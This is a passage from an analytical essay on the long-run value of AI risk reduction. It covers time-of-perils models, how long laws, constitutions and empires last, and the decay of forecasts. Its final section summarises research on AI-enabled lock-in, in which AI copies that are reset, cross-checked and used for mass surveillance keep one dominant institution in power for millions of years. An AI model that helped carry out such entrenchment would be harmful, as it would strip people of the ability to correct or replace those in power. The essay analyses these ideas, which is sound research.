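Value could also shrink. Thorstad cites projections by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. At ten billion people per century, that is two or three centuries' worth. He acknowledges that such long projections are uncertain and that digital minds could be an exception, since someone could program them to value expansion. If the projections are right, raising the birth rate could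 matter more for the long-term future than preventing extinction.

A permanent reduction, which removes the same fraction of risk from every century, does better than a one-period reduction, though by less than one might expect. If risk falls from h to (1 − f) × h for good, the gain is

(v ÷ h) × f ÷ (1 − f).

With h at 20 percent and f at 10 percent, this comes to about 0.56v. Permanence adds so little because humanity still faces an 18 percent risk every century, so its expected future grows only from 4 centuries to about 4.56. Removing 90 percent of the risk from every century would be worth 45v. Eliminating risk entirely for N centuries, after which it returned to its old level, would add exactly N centuries of value. Thorstad thinks an institution founded today might plausibly reduce risk for a few hundred years, but he doubts that it or its successors would still be doing so in millions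 of years.

This is also the background to Thorstad's complaint about Bostrom's calculation, in which a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk saves a hundred million lives. That reduction is in cumulative risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the next billion years. Over N centuries with risk h in each, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − h)^N, and a billion years is ten million centuries. At 20 percent risk per century, the chance of surviving them all is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros. For that chance to reach 10⁻⁸, the risk must fall to about 1.8 in a million in every century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low.) So an action that raised the chance of survival by 10⁻⁸ would have to cut the risk in every century by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

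He concludes that lowering cumulative risk is a coordination problem between generations. If the target is one in a million per century and the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Those generations would each bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and nobody alive today can punish them for being careless.

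However, Bostrom's figure seems this hard to meet only if risk is the same in every century. If risk fell to one in ten million per century after this one, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting the full billion years, provided it survived this century. An action that lowered only this century's risk, by 3 × 10⁻⁸, would then be enough to meet Bostrom's figure.

### If the danger is temporary

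The time of perils, the hypothesis that later risk will be far lower than today's, takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan. To add it to the model, let h₁ be the risk this century and h₂ the risk in every later one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by f × h₁, but survival is now worth v ÷ h₂. The value is therefore

f × v × (h₁ ÷ h₂).

In the simple model, the ratio of this century's risk to the risk in each later century is 1. If risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent per century afterwards, the ratio is 2,000, and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 200v instead of 0.1v.

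High risk in later centuries therefore lowers the value of AI risk work, while high risk this century, taken alone, raises it.

Someone who finds the hypothesis very doubtful might give it a credence of 1 percent and otherwise expect risk to stay at 20 percent. The expected value is then

0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v.

About 95 percent of the expected value of surviving this century comes from a hypothesis that the person thinks is almost certainly false. That hypothesis provides most of the value at any credence above about 1 in 2,000. These probabilities are much larger than those in Pascal's mugging, but they concern how dangerous the world will be for the next 10,000 centuries, which nobody has data on.

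In Tarsney's model, people who are unsure about λ should value risk work more, because the low values of λ dominate the average. Uncertainty about h has no such effect in the simple model, because the cut is worth f × v whether the constant risk h is 20 percent or one in a million, and so the average is also f × v. A small credence in low future risk matters here only if present risk is high in the same scenario.

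The danger may also last longer than a century. If N is the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, the value becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − h₁)^N] + f × h₁ × (1 − h₁)^(N−1) × v × (1 − h₂) ÷ h₂.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The rest is the gain from the safe period, and it shrinks by a fifth with each extra century of danger if h₁ is 20 percent. For a cut of one tenth this century, the formula gives:

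| Later risk per century | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares humanity facing existential risk to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, the person should do a lot to stay alive until Monday. If it lasts all year, survival is practically hopeless, and it makes more sense to enjoy the days that remain.

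A cut in risk is worth much more if it lasts for the whole dangerous period. With ten dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 percent, removing a tenth of the risk from all ten is worth about 300v, compared with 26.9v for removing a tenth from this century only.

### Several dangerous periods, and cuts that expire

Muñoz Morán uses years instead of centuries, so that a cut in risk can last for any number of years. He calls that number persistence. It counts only the years the cut itself lasts, not the years of survival it may secure.

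In one of his examples, the risk is 0.22 percent a year for a century, which adds up to a one-in-five chance of extinction. It then falls to 0.01 percent a year, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth about 28.6 years of the world as it is now, because it raises the chance of survival by a factor of about 1.0056 and the expected future without it is about 5,100 years.

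His full set of twenty scenarios combines five paths for value with four for risk. Risk can stay constant, decline gradually, fall after one time of perils, or fall and then rise again in a second one. He calls these dangerous periods great filters, which a civilisation has to get through to last. AI might be the first, and hostile aliens or the death of the Sun might come later.

Here are some of his results for removing 0.01 percent of the risk (one part in ten thousand), measured in years of the present world:

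| The cut lasts | Constant risk, constant value | Time of perils, constant value | Two filters, constant value | Time of perils, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 10,900 |
| 5 years | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 0.0073 | 54,600 |
| 50 years | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 546,000 |
| 500 years | 0.030 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.29 million |
| 2,000 years | 0.044 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 2.02 million |

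The top left figure again uses the simple model, with f × v equal to one ten-thousandth of a year. Adding a second filter lowers the value of a five-year cut in risk by about 18 percent, but raises the value of a 2,000-year cut, which presumably lasts long enough to help with both filters.

Making a risk reduction last longer has diminishing returns. If risk and value stay constant, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one that lasts a single year, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by less than half. A civilisation benefits from lower risk in later years only if it survives until then, and many don't. Muñoz Morán suspects that very few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and someone else may eventually do the same thing.

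His assumptions about growth matter far more than his assumptions about persistence. In a time-of-perils scenario, switching from constant value to cubic growth makes a five-year cut in risk about six million times more valuable. He advises against putting much confidence in any one estimate, because there is so little data to fit the model to. An annual risk of 0.01 percent may also be less optimistic than it sounds, since it amounts to about 1 percent per century and leaves about a 4 in 10⁴⁴ chance of lasting another million years. If a mature civilisation would be safer than that, the values would be larger.

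All twenty scenarios have finite value even if the universe lasts forever, because risk never falls to zero in any of them. This rules out a scenario that would dominate at every credence, however small, but a scenario with a minuscule credence can still outweigh the others. For example, a one-in-a-million credence in a time of perils with cubic growth adds about 0.055 years to the value of a five-year cut in risk, over a hundred times the entire value of that cut under constant risk and constant value. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, which summarises the work, therefore goes too far when it infers that a minuscule credence in one scenario cannot overshadow the others.

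Muñoz Morán assumes that the future is good and leaves efforts to make it better for later research. As a rough comparison, raising this century's chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent multiplies the expected value of the whole future by 1.025, whatever the later risks are. An action that made every future century 2.5 percent better would be worth as much, provided the improvement lasted. If future centuries had negative value on average, surviving would make things worse, but improving those centuries would still help.

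### Reasons to expect risk to fall

The value of surviving this century therefore depends heavily on whether risk will soon fall by a large factor. Thorstad thinks such a fall would be surprising, because pessimists attribute the high risk to powerful new technologies, and later technologies will probably be more powerful still. The 2022 version of his argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, says the hypothesis that risk will fall this way is probably false. In the published version, he says only that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive, and he leaves out the argument that advanced AI could itself end the danger.

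A pessimist can reply that permanently high risk would be surprising too. Humanity has survived for thousands of centuries, so risk was presumably low for most of them. If it rose only recently, the prediction that it will stay high needs as much explanation as the prediction that it will fall. Perhaps only a limited number of inventions could kill everyone, and each is most dangerous while it is new. This reply makes a fall in risk more plausible, but it does not show that risk will fall within a century or two, or by a factor of two thousand.

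Sagan and Ord expect risk to fall as humanity grows wiser. They think that humanity's power has outgrown its judgement and that judgement may catch up. Ord describes humanity as an adolescent who could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad doubts that those virtues would reduce risk enough. A united world would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India, which each have more than 15 percent. He infers that unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to countries of these sizes, which is far less than the hypothesis needs. This calculation leaves out arms races, which unity might end. He also expects voters to reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

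Thorstad thinks better of an economic argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so a sensible society moves workers and researchers from making consumer goods to making itself safe. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β describe how strongly each affects risk. Risk may climb for several centuries while society is still fairly poor. But if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and ε is not too much larger than β, the best policy eventually drives risk towards zero so fast that humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar curve, rising as countries industrialise and falling once they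 are rich.

Thorstad objects that most pessimists fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens, rather than consumption. The risks from these grow with technology, which increases both consumption and safety in the model, and safety research can create dangers of its own. Technology that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord thinks that developing it would be a bad idea for this reason. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his result also requires society to divide its resources in the best possible way. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave the spending to others. Pessimists themselves complain that governments spend far too little on safety, which makes it awkward for them to rely on a model in which governments spend the right amount.

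Others hope that settling space will lower the risk. If ten settlements each had an independent 20 percent chance of destruction in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in ten million. But as Tarsney noted, spreading out helps most against natural disasters, and Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague could travel from one settlement to the next. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine that had taken control of Earth. If even one percentage point of the 20 came from disasters that would destroy every settlement at once, the risk of losing them all would never fall below 1 percent per century, however many settlements there were.

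The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settlements around distant stars would have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light. That would protect them, but people will need many millennia to spread that far. If risk stays at 20 percent per century in the meantime, the chance of surviving 5,000 years is about 1 in 70,000.

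## How long institutions and values have lasted in history

The calculations so far take the rate of later disasters as given, but changing that rate can raise or lower the value of AI risk work thousands of times over. There is little historical evidence about human extinction, which hasn't happened, but far more about how long laws, constitutions, states and attitudes have lasted. This evidence is relevant because much AI risk work tries to establish laws and institutions, and because some hopes for a safer future depend on an institution that prevents disasters for a very long time.

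Most historical data show only how long things lasted, not how much they depended on a particular choice, which *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* calls contingency.

### Laws that narrowly passed or failed

One exception is a study of American referendums by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced more than 800 state policies that voters had decided since 1900 by a margin within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Proposals that barely pass probably resemble those that barely fail in most other ways, so comparing their later histories comes close to an experiment. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

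After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed in referendums are in force, against just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed, so the vote itself accounts for a gap of about 40 percentage points. These figures can only come from the oldest referendums in the sample. The gap narrows in the first few decades as many of the failed proposals pass at a later attempt, and much more slowly after that. Freitas-Groff thinks a narrow win adds at least 100 years to a policy's time in force on average, whereas charities that evaluate political campaigns had often assumed about five.

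He attributes this mainly to fading attention. Once a vote is over, most people stop thinking about the policy, whichever way it went. He found no evidence that voters change their minds or that passing a policy builds support for it. The effect is weaker for policies that affect many people or that received heavy news coverage before the vote. It is also about a quarter smaller after 100 years for proposals with more than 55 percent support, because those would probably have passed eventually. In the US Congress, failed proposals often return later in a weaker form. Laws on AI now attract intense political interest, so they may be less persistent than the average policy in his sample.

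If the effect kept shrinking at its average first-century pace, about 1 part in 10,000 would remain after 1,000 years (0.4¹⁰). That probably overstates how much politics would erode the effect, because the decline slows with time. But Freitas-Groff also suggests that technology may limit a policy's impact more than repeal does. A safety rule can remain law but no longer protect anyone if nobody builds the kind of machine it covers.

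### Constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers nearly every independent state from 1789 to 2006. It counts 792 constitutions, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. It treats a constitution as ended when a government suspends it, or replaces it without following that constitution's rules for amendment.

By one estimate, half of all constitutions end within 18 years and only 19 percent last 50. The average lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa. Constitutions show no sign of having become more durable. Those written up to the First World War lasted 21 years on average and later ones 12, although the mix of countries has also changed. Sweden kept one constitution for 165 years before replacing it in 1974.

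A constitution's risk of being replaced peaks at around ten years of age and again at around thirty-five. The risk falls with age overall, but stays fairly high until almost fifty. Too few constitutions last longer than that to estimate the risk reliably.

Much of a constitution's content may survive its replacement. Across 92 features, Elkins and colleagues find a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, compared with 0.98 between an amended constitution and its earlier version. Political systems and constitutions also end at different times. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Augusto Pinochet commissioned, outlasted his dictatorship, and Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single constitution.

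Constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend. If a president wants more power than the constitution allows and can't easily change the relevant clause, he has a reason to replace the whole document. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve particular values through written rules, since the rules last partly because later generations can change them.

### Empires and states

Larger political units last longer, but researchers disagree about how their risk of collapse changes with age. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 ancient empires that lasted about 220 years on average, and found that an old empire was as likely to collapse in the next year as a young one. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. These lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210, close to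 the median of 207 that a constant rate of collapse would produce.

Chinese emperors' reigns show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* finds that they ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, so an emperor on the throne at any time had about a 50% chance of being gone ten years later.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues found instead that, among 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, the risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries or so, then levelled off. Co-author Luke Kemp reports in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the team found the same pattern in a second database of 291 states and societies, and that it remained when they left out dynasties. The team suggests that inequality, environmental damage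 or growing complexity may make older states more fragile.

The disagreement may partly reflect what each dataset includes. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one and each Chinese dynasty as separate. His statistical test is also weak, because he takes the average lifespan from the same data he compares with the curve, which makes a good fit more likely. He acknowledges that passing the test does not prove the rate is constant.

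His constant rate fits the longest-lived empires worst, and they matter most for very long futures. At that rate, about six of the 168 empires should have lasted more than 1,000 years, and five did. But the expected number lasting 2,000 years is only 0.2, and two on his list lasted about that long, Elam in what is now Iran and the Pandyan dynasty in southern India. Two cases are too few to establish anything, and each depends on where historians draw the boundaries, but they suggest that extrapolating from typical empires could underestimate the chance of lasting extremely long.

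All these figures depend on what counts as an end. Kemp notes that a state may end through a coup that most of its subjects barely notice, or through a collapse in which writing and government disappear. Historians also disagree about dates. For example, the end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1204 or 1453. Kemp's team therefore used early and late estimates for each state.

In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that it is unclear whether today's states will follow the old pattern, and that technology and international trade may now stabilise them.

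### Attitudes that outlast governments

Customs and attitudes can survive the states in which they formed. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, 2011) combines modern surveys with estimates of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. Respondents from the most heavily raided groups have less trust in their neighbours, relatives and local governments.

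In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350 with towns that did not. Nearly six centuries later, the towns with medieval attacks saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party more votes in 1928. The connection was much weaker in towns of the Hanseatic League, whose merchants traded across northern Europe.

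*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Melissa Dell, 2010) studies the mita, a system under which the Spanish forced communities in Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. It compares places on either side of the mita's boundary in Peru and finds that households inside the boundary now consume about 25 percent less. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) studies the plough, which requires more upper-body strength than the hoe and so favoured men in farm work. It finds that descendants of societies that used the plough hold less equal views about men and women, and that fewer of the women have paid jobs.

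If these effects are real, some human actions shape behaviour for at least several centuries. The economist Morgan Kelly doubts that many of the effects are real. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he points out that neighbouring places share soil, climate, language and much else, so a study of 500 districts may contain far fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence.

If someone colours two maps separately and at random, except that neighbouring districts on each map get similar colours, a few large patches will often overlap by chance. In a standard statistical test, every district inside an overlap counts as a separate coincidence, so the maps will appear almost certainly related.

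Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced their main historical variables with artificial patterns of this kind, and the patterns often explained the modern data better than the real variables did. In a follow-up, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he adjusted 25 studies for broad geographical trends. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Kelly and the econometrician Timothy Conley later proposed a correction that adds smooth geographical trends to the analysis and groups places into a few large clusters.

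*The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a Broadstreet review of this literature, replies that spatial correlation could be biasing the estimates, but that many papers correct for it. Some study designs also partly protect against this bias. Alesina and his co-authors studied the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws and in the same economy but whose ancestors came from different farming societies, so conditions where they live now cannot explain the differences between them. Spatial correlation between the ancestral homelands could still affect the results, though, because people from the same region may share customs that have nothing to do with ploughs.

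These findings are not a representative sample of how long cultural effects last, because researchers study cases where they suspect a connection, and journals prefer to publish the connections they find. Nobody has a list of all the medieval massacres, taxes and inventions that left no trace. The referendum and constitution studies are more useful for judging this, because they start from a defined set of events and cover the failures as well as the successes.

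Studies that work backwards from a surviving difference cannot show that anyone could have predicted it, so even a perfectly measured effect may not help someone planning an action. Spanish officials imposed the mita to obtain silver and did not plan its effect on how much Peruvian households would consume two centuries after it ended. Farmers adopted the plough to grow food. A donor who wants to improve the distant future has to know beforehand which action will have a lasting effect and whether that effect will be good.

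### From centuries to a million years

People who argue that institutions can last often point to the very old ones that still exist. This risks survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its survivors. Suppose 1,000 institutions each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing every year. After 5,000 years, about seven will remain. Anyone who studied only those seven might attribute their survival to wise founders or sound design, although they had the same yearly chance of failing as the other 993.

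A similar problem affects estimates of humanity's own extinction risk. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, which would normally be good evidence that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below about 1 in 100,000. But if humans had died out, nobody would be here to estimate the risk, and philosophers disagree about how much that weakens the evidence.

If an institution has an average life of 1,000 years, over three times the average for Ciliberti's empires, and its failure rate never changes, its chance of lasting a million years is

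e^(−1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) = e^(−1,000) ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁴.

Even the 10⁴⁵ future lives in the largest estimate mentioned earlier could not compensate for odds like that.

However, this assumes that the failure rate is known. Now suppose someone has 99 percent credence in that rate and 1 percent credence in a rate of one in a million per year. The chance of lasting a million years becomes

0.99 × 10⁻⁴³⁴ + 0.01 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.4 percent.

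The institution's expected lifespan rises from 1,000 years to about 11,000, mostly because of the 1 percent credence, as in Tarsney's average over λ. An assumption about the institution, rather than any new evidence, has replaced an absurdly small probability with a moderately small one.

No historical record could confirm a failure rate as low as one in a million per year. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that, an observer would need N institution-years without a failure, where e^(−N ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.05. That makes N about 3 million (ten institutions that each last 100 years supply 1,000 institution-years). Ciliberti's 168 empires supply about 50,000, and all of them collapsed. Even 200 states that had all survived since the invention of writing, some 5,000 years ago, would supply only a million.

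Showing that nullifying events are rare enough to meet Tarsney's threshold in the settlement model, one every 7,400 years, would take about 22,000 years of records without a failure. That much evidence could exist in principle, but the political institutions with enough recorded years have failed many times, and a rate of one failure every 300 years is more than twenty times too high.

So the 1 percent credence can reasonably apply only to an institution unlike any on record, such as a government that advanced AI keeps in place. The historical record is strong evidence that institutions run by mortal people with rivals and successors don't last forever, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions without those features. No dataset can determine how much weaker, so that is a matter of judgement.

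A failure rate that falls with age also makes very long survival more likely. The table compares three institutions with an average lifespan of 1,000 years. The first has a constant failure rate, so its chance of surviving to an age of t years is e^(−t/1,000). The second has a rate that halves whenever its age quadruples, and its chance is e^(−√(t/500)), which is a case of the Weibull curve that Elkins and colleagues fit to constitutions. The third has a rate that eventually halves whenever its age doubles, and its chance is 1 ÷ (1 + t/1,000)².

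| Failure rate | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| Halves when age quadruples | 64% | 24% | 1.1% | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Eventually halves when age doubles | 83% | 25% | 0.8% | 10⁻⁶ |

The second and third institutions have almost the same chance of lasting 1,000 years, and similar chances of lasting 10,000. At a million years, their chances differ by a factor of more than ten trillion. A historian with excellent data on the first 10,000 years could still be wrong by that much about the chance of lasting a million, and real datasets on institutions cover far less than 10,000 years.

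It is also uncertain whether institutions become more or less likely to fail as they age. Constitutions seem to become safer with age, at least for the few decades with enough data, while the states in Scheffer and colleagues' sample became more fragile and then stayed that way. A group's failure rate can also fall without any member getting stronger, since the fragile ones may fail first. A certain mixture of constant failure rates would produce exactly the third curve in the table.

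### How quickly forecasts lose accuracy

A donor also has to predict what an action will do, which is a separate problem from whether institutions last. Tarsney noted that no known set of forecasts reaches more than a century ahead, but research on shorter periods can at least show how fast accuracy declines.

One approach predicts a programme's later results from its early ones, such as adult earnings from children's test scores. David Rhys Bernard of Rethink Priorities, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang checked this method against the known long-run results of nine randomised trials in poor countries. The predictions tended to be too low. This is a reason not to assume that benefits always fade faster than expected, but "long-run" in such trials means years or decades.

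In a report for Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence*, Bernard estimates from data how uncertainty grows with time, and shows why someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule may put less and less weight on longer-term estimates. Before seeing a forecast, such a person already has some expectation about the size of the effect. With normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the weight on the forecast is

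prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance),

where the prior variance measures how widely effects of this kind vary, and the error variance measures how far such forecasts usually miss.

Suppose the prior expectation is no effect, the two variances are equal for forecasts ten years ahead, and the error variance grows in proportion to time. The forecast then gets half the weight at ten years, 9 percent at 100 years and 1 percent at 1,000. If an analyst predicts the same benefit every year for a million years, the adjusted total equals only about 115 years of that benefit, including 24 from the first century. If the error variance grows with the square of time instead, the total is less than 16 years, however long the future is.

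These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that imprecise forecasts can reduce the weight given to the far future even without any nullifying events. The result depends on how quickly the stakes grow. If settlers spread through space and value rises with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's model, a weight that falls only in proportion to time will not offset that growth. The result also depends on the prior. A normal distribution centred on zero treats enormous effects as practically impossible, so it assumes without argument that preventing extinction does not have them. Trials of school programmes and cash grants can show how quickly the benefits of those interventions become hard to predict, but none of them tested an action that determined whether later generations would exist.

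Some effects last because nobody can reverse them. A conservation programme that saves a species from extinction may still be making a difference in a million years, since an extinct species does not come back and evolution may take millions of years to produce anything comparable. But it is very hard to say whether the animals alive then, or anyone else, will be better off for it.

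## How advanced AI could make an outcome permanent

Institutions without mortal leaders, rivals or successors have never existed, so history offers little evidence about them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to build one that could last for millions or even trillions of years. If they are right, the rate of nullifying events could fall to almost zero after some date.

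Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They call a feature of the world locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition covers extinction, as well as a dictatorship whose leader could change course on any day but almost certainly never will.

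### From stored values to a dominant institution

A long-lived institution needs a record of its aims that doesn't decay or become ambiguous. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, people could store a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing hard cases with the founders, and consult it whenever a new question came up. Its task could be as simple as enforcing a ban on certain weapons or as complicated as working out what a particular group of people would have wanted.

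Computers can keep such a record intact by checking copies against each other. A reply in the forum discussion of *AGI and lock in*, to which the paper links, estimates how many copies this would take. In ordinary computer memory, each bit has a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day of flipping at random, so a single bit has only a 0.4 percent chance of staying correct for a billion years. Now suppose the computer stores every bit several times and resets all the copies to the majority value once a day. An error then persists only if most of the copies flip on the same day. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would still collect about two million errors. With five, the expected number of errors is

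10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ × (3.65 × 10¹¹ days) × (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) ≈ 10⁻⁴,

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three copies out of five. Backups at five separate sites protect against fires and earthquakes. Even if each site has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident every day, there is a 99.96 percent chance that at least one is working at all times. So it takes about 25 petabytes of storage to preserve one petabyte for a billion years.

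These figures assume that the errors and accidents are independent. If a shared cause, such as a faulty update or a world war, had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying all five sites, the chance of lasting a billion years would fall to 37 percent. The same cause would barely reduce the chance of lasting a million years.

The institution also needs workers who carry out its aims. Human regimes often fall because soldiers refuse orders or a new leader has different aims. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so an immortal leader would still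 need loyal subordinates.

AGI workers would not age, and developers could copy them, test them in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read their intentions directly. Making them pursue the intended aims is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level systems would be good enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban any AI that might outcompete them. Their values would only need to match the founders' roughly, since a founder might choose one imperfect handover to an AI over hundreds of imperfect handovers to later generations.

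AI workers might still change their aims as they learned more. For important decisions, the institution could restart the original version of an AI, brief several copies in different ways and see whether they agreed. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, and majority votes would cancel out random changes. If some argument kept corrupting the systems, the institution could stop them from encountering it. In an extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress. A stagnant society could preserve its values more easily, but it might still be stuck on Earth when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

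None of this protects the institution from enemies, so the argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else, and use them to stop anyone from making weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space. In principle, it could assign a separate AI to watch each person. The authors estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to that of a human brain. Watching eight billion people around the clock at that price would cost $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. The authors expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer, and they think far lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

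Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power could wait for the sky to clear. That leaves few ways for the institution to end. It might meet a more powerful alien civilisation, run out of usable energy, or be destroyed by a physical event that affected the whole universe. Under the cited models, contact with aliens is probably billions of years away.

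They consider the claims about storing values and defending an established institution solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI's aims might change. They are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, since complete stagnation could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

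Lock-in involves the technical problems of storage, alignment, supervision and protection from disasters, but it also requires political steps. Someone has to acquire dominance, choose what to preserve, and decide to bind everyone who comes later. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume that these political steps have been taken. Their third main claim is conditional on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They repeatedly describe their argument as one about whether lock-in is feasible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would choose it.

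### How likely its proponents think it is

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events within present lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence. He is replying to people who think that extinction is permanent but that the effects of everything else eventually fade. He thinks what lasts is usually a set of values, which may include a method for revising them, rather than a particular person or government.

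One of his examples is an AGI that enforces a constitution. Officials could reload the original AGI to check its successors, which he compares to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Other mechanisms need less planning. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that designed its citizens to be loyal wouldn't need to spy on them. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, even without a grand plan for the future.

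MacAskill also argues that a government wouldn't need to have the technology for permanent rule at the start. Suppose its leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years, and in that time make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. After 17 stages, they would have ruled for 1.3 million years. If each stage had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all 17 would be 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, the overall chance would be about 1 in 131,000.

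The argument relies on the regime's failure rate roughly halving every time the regime's age doubles. Better technology for staying in power would reduce that rate, but it might not do so fast enough, and others might be developing ways to overthrow the regime.

MacAskill says he isn't confident that events of this kind will happen. Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure could reflect a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing, or a near-certainty that it settles about a third of what is now uncertain. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly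 accelerates its own development) begins within ten years at more than one in three. He offers these estimates as personal judgements and does not derive them from a model.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) say only that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time if AI systems helped to enforce it. They also suggest that countries might use AI to make commitments they could never withdraw, such as a threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if retaliating would greatly harm them.

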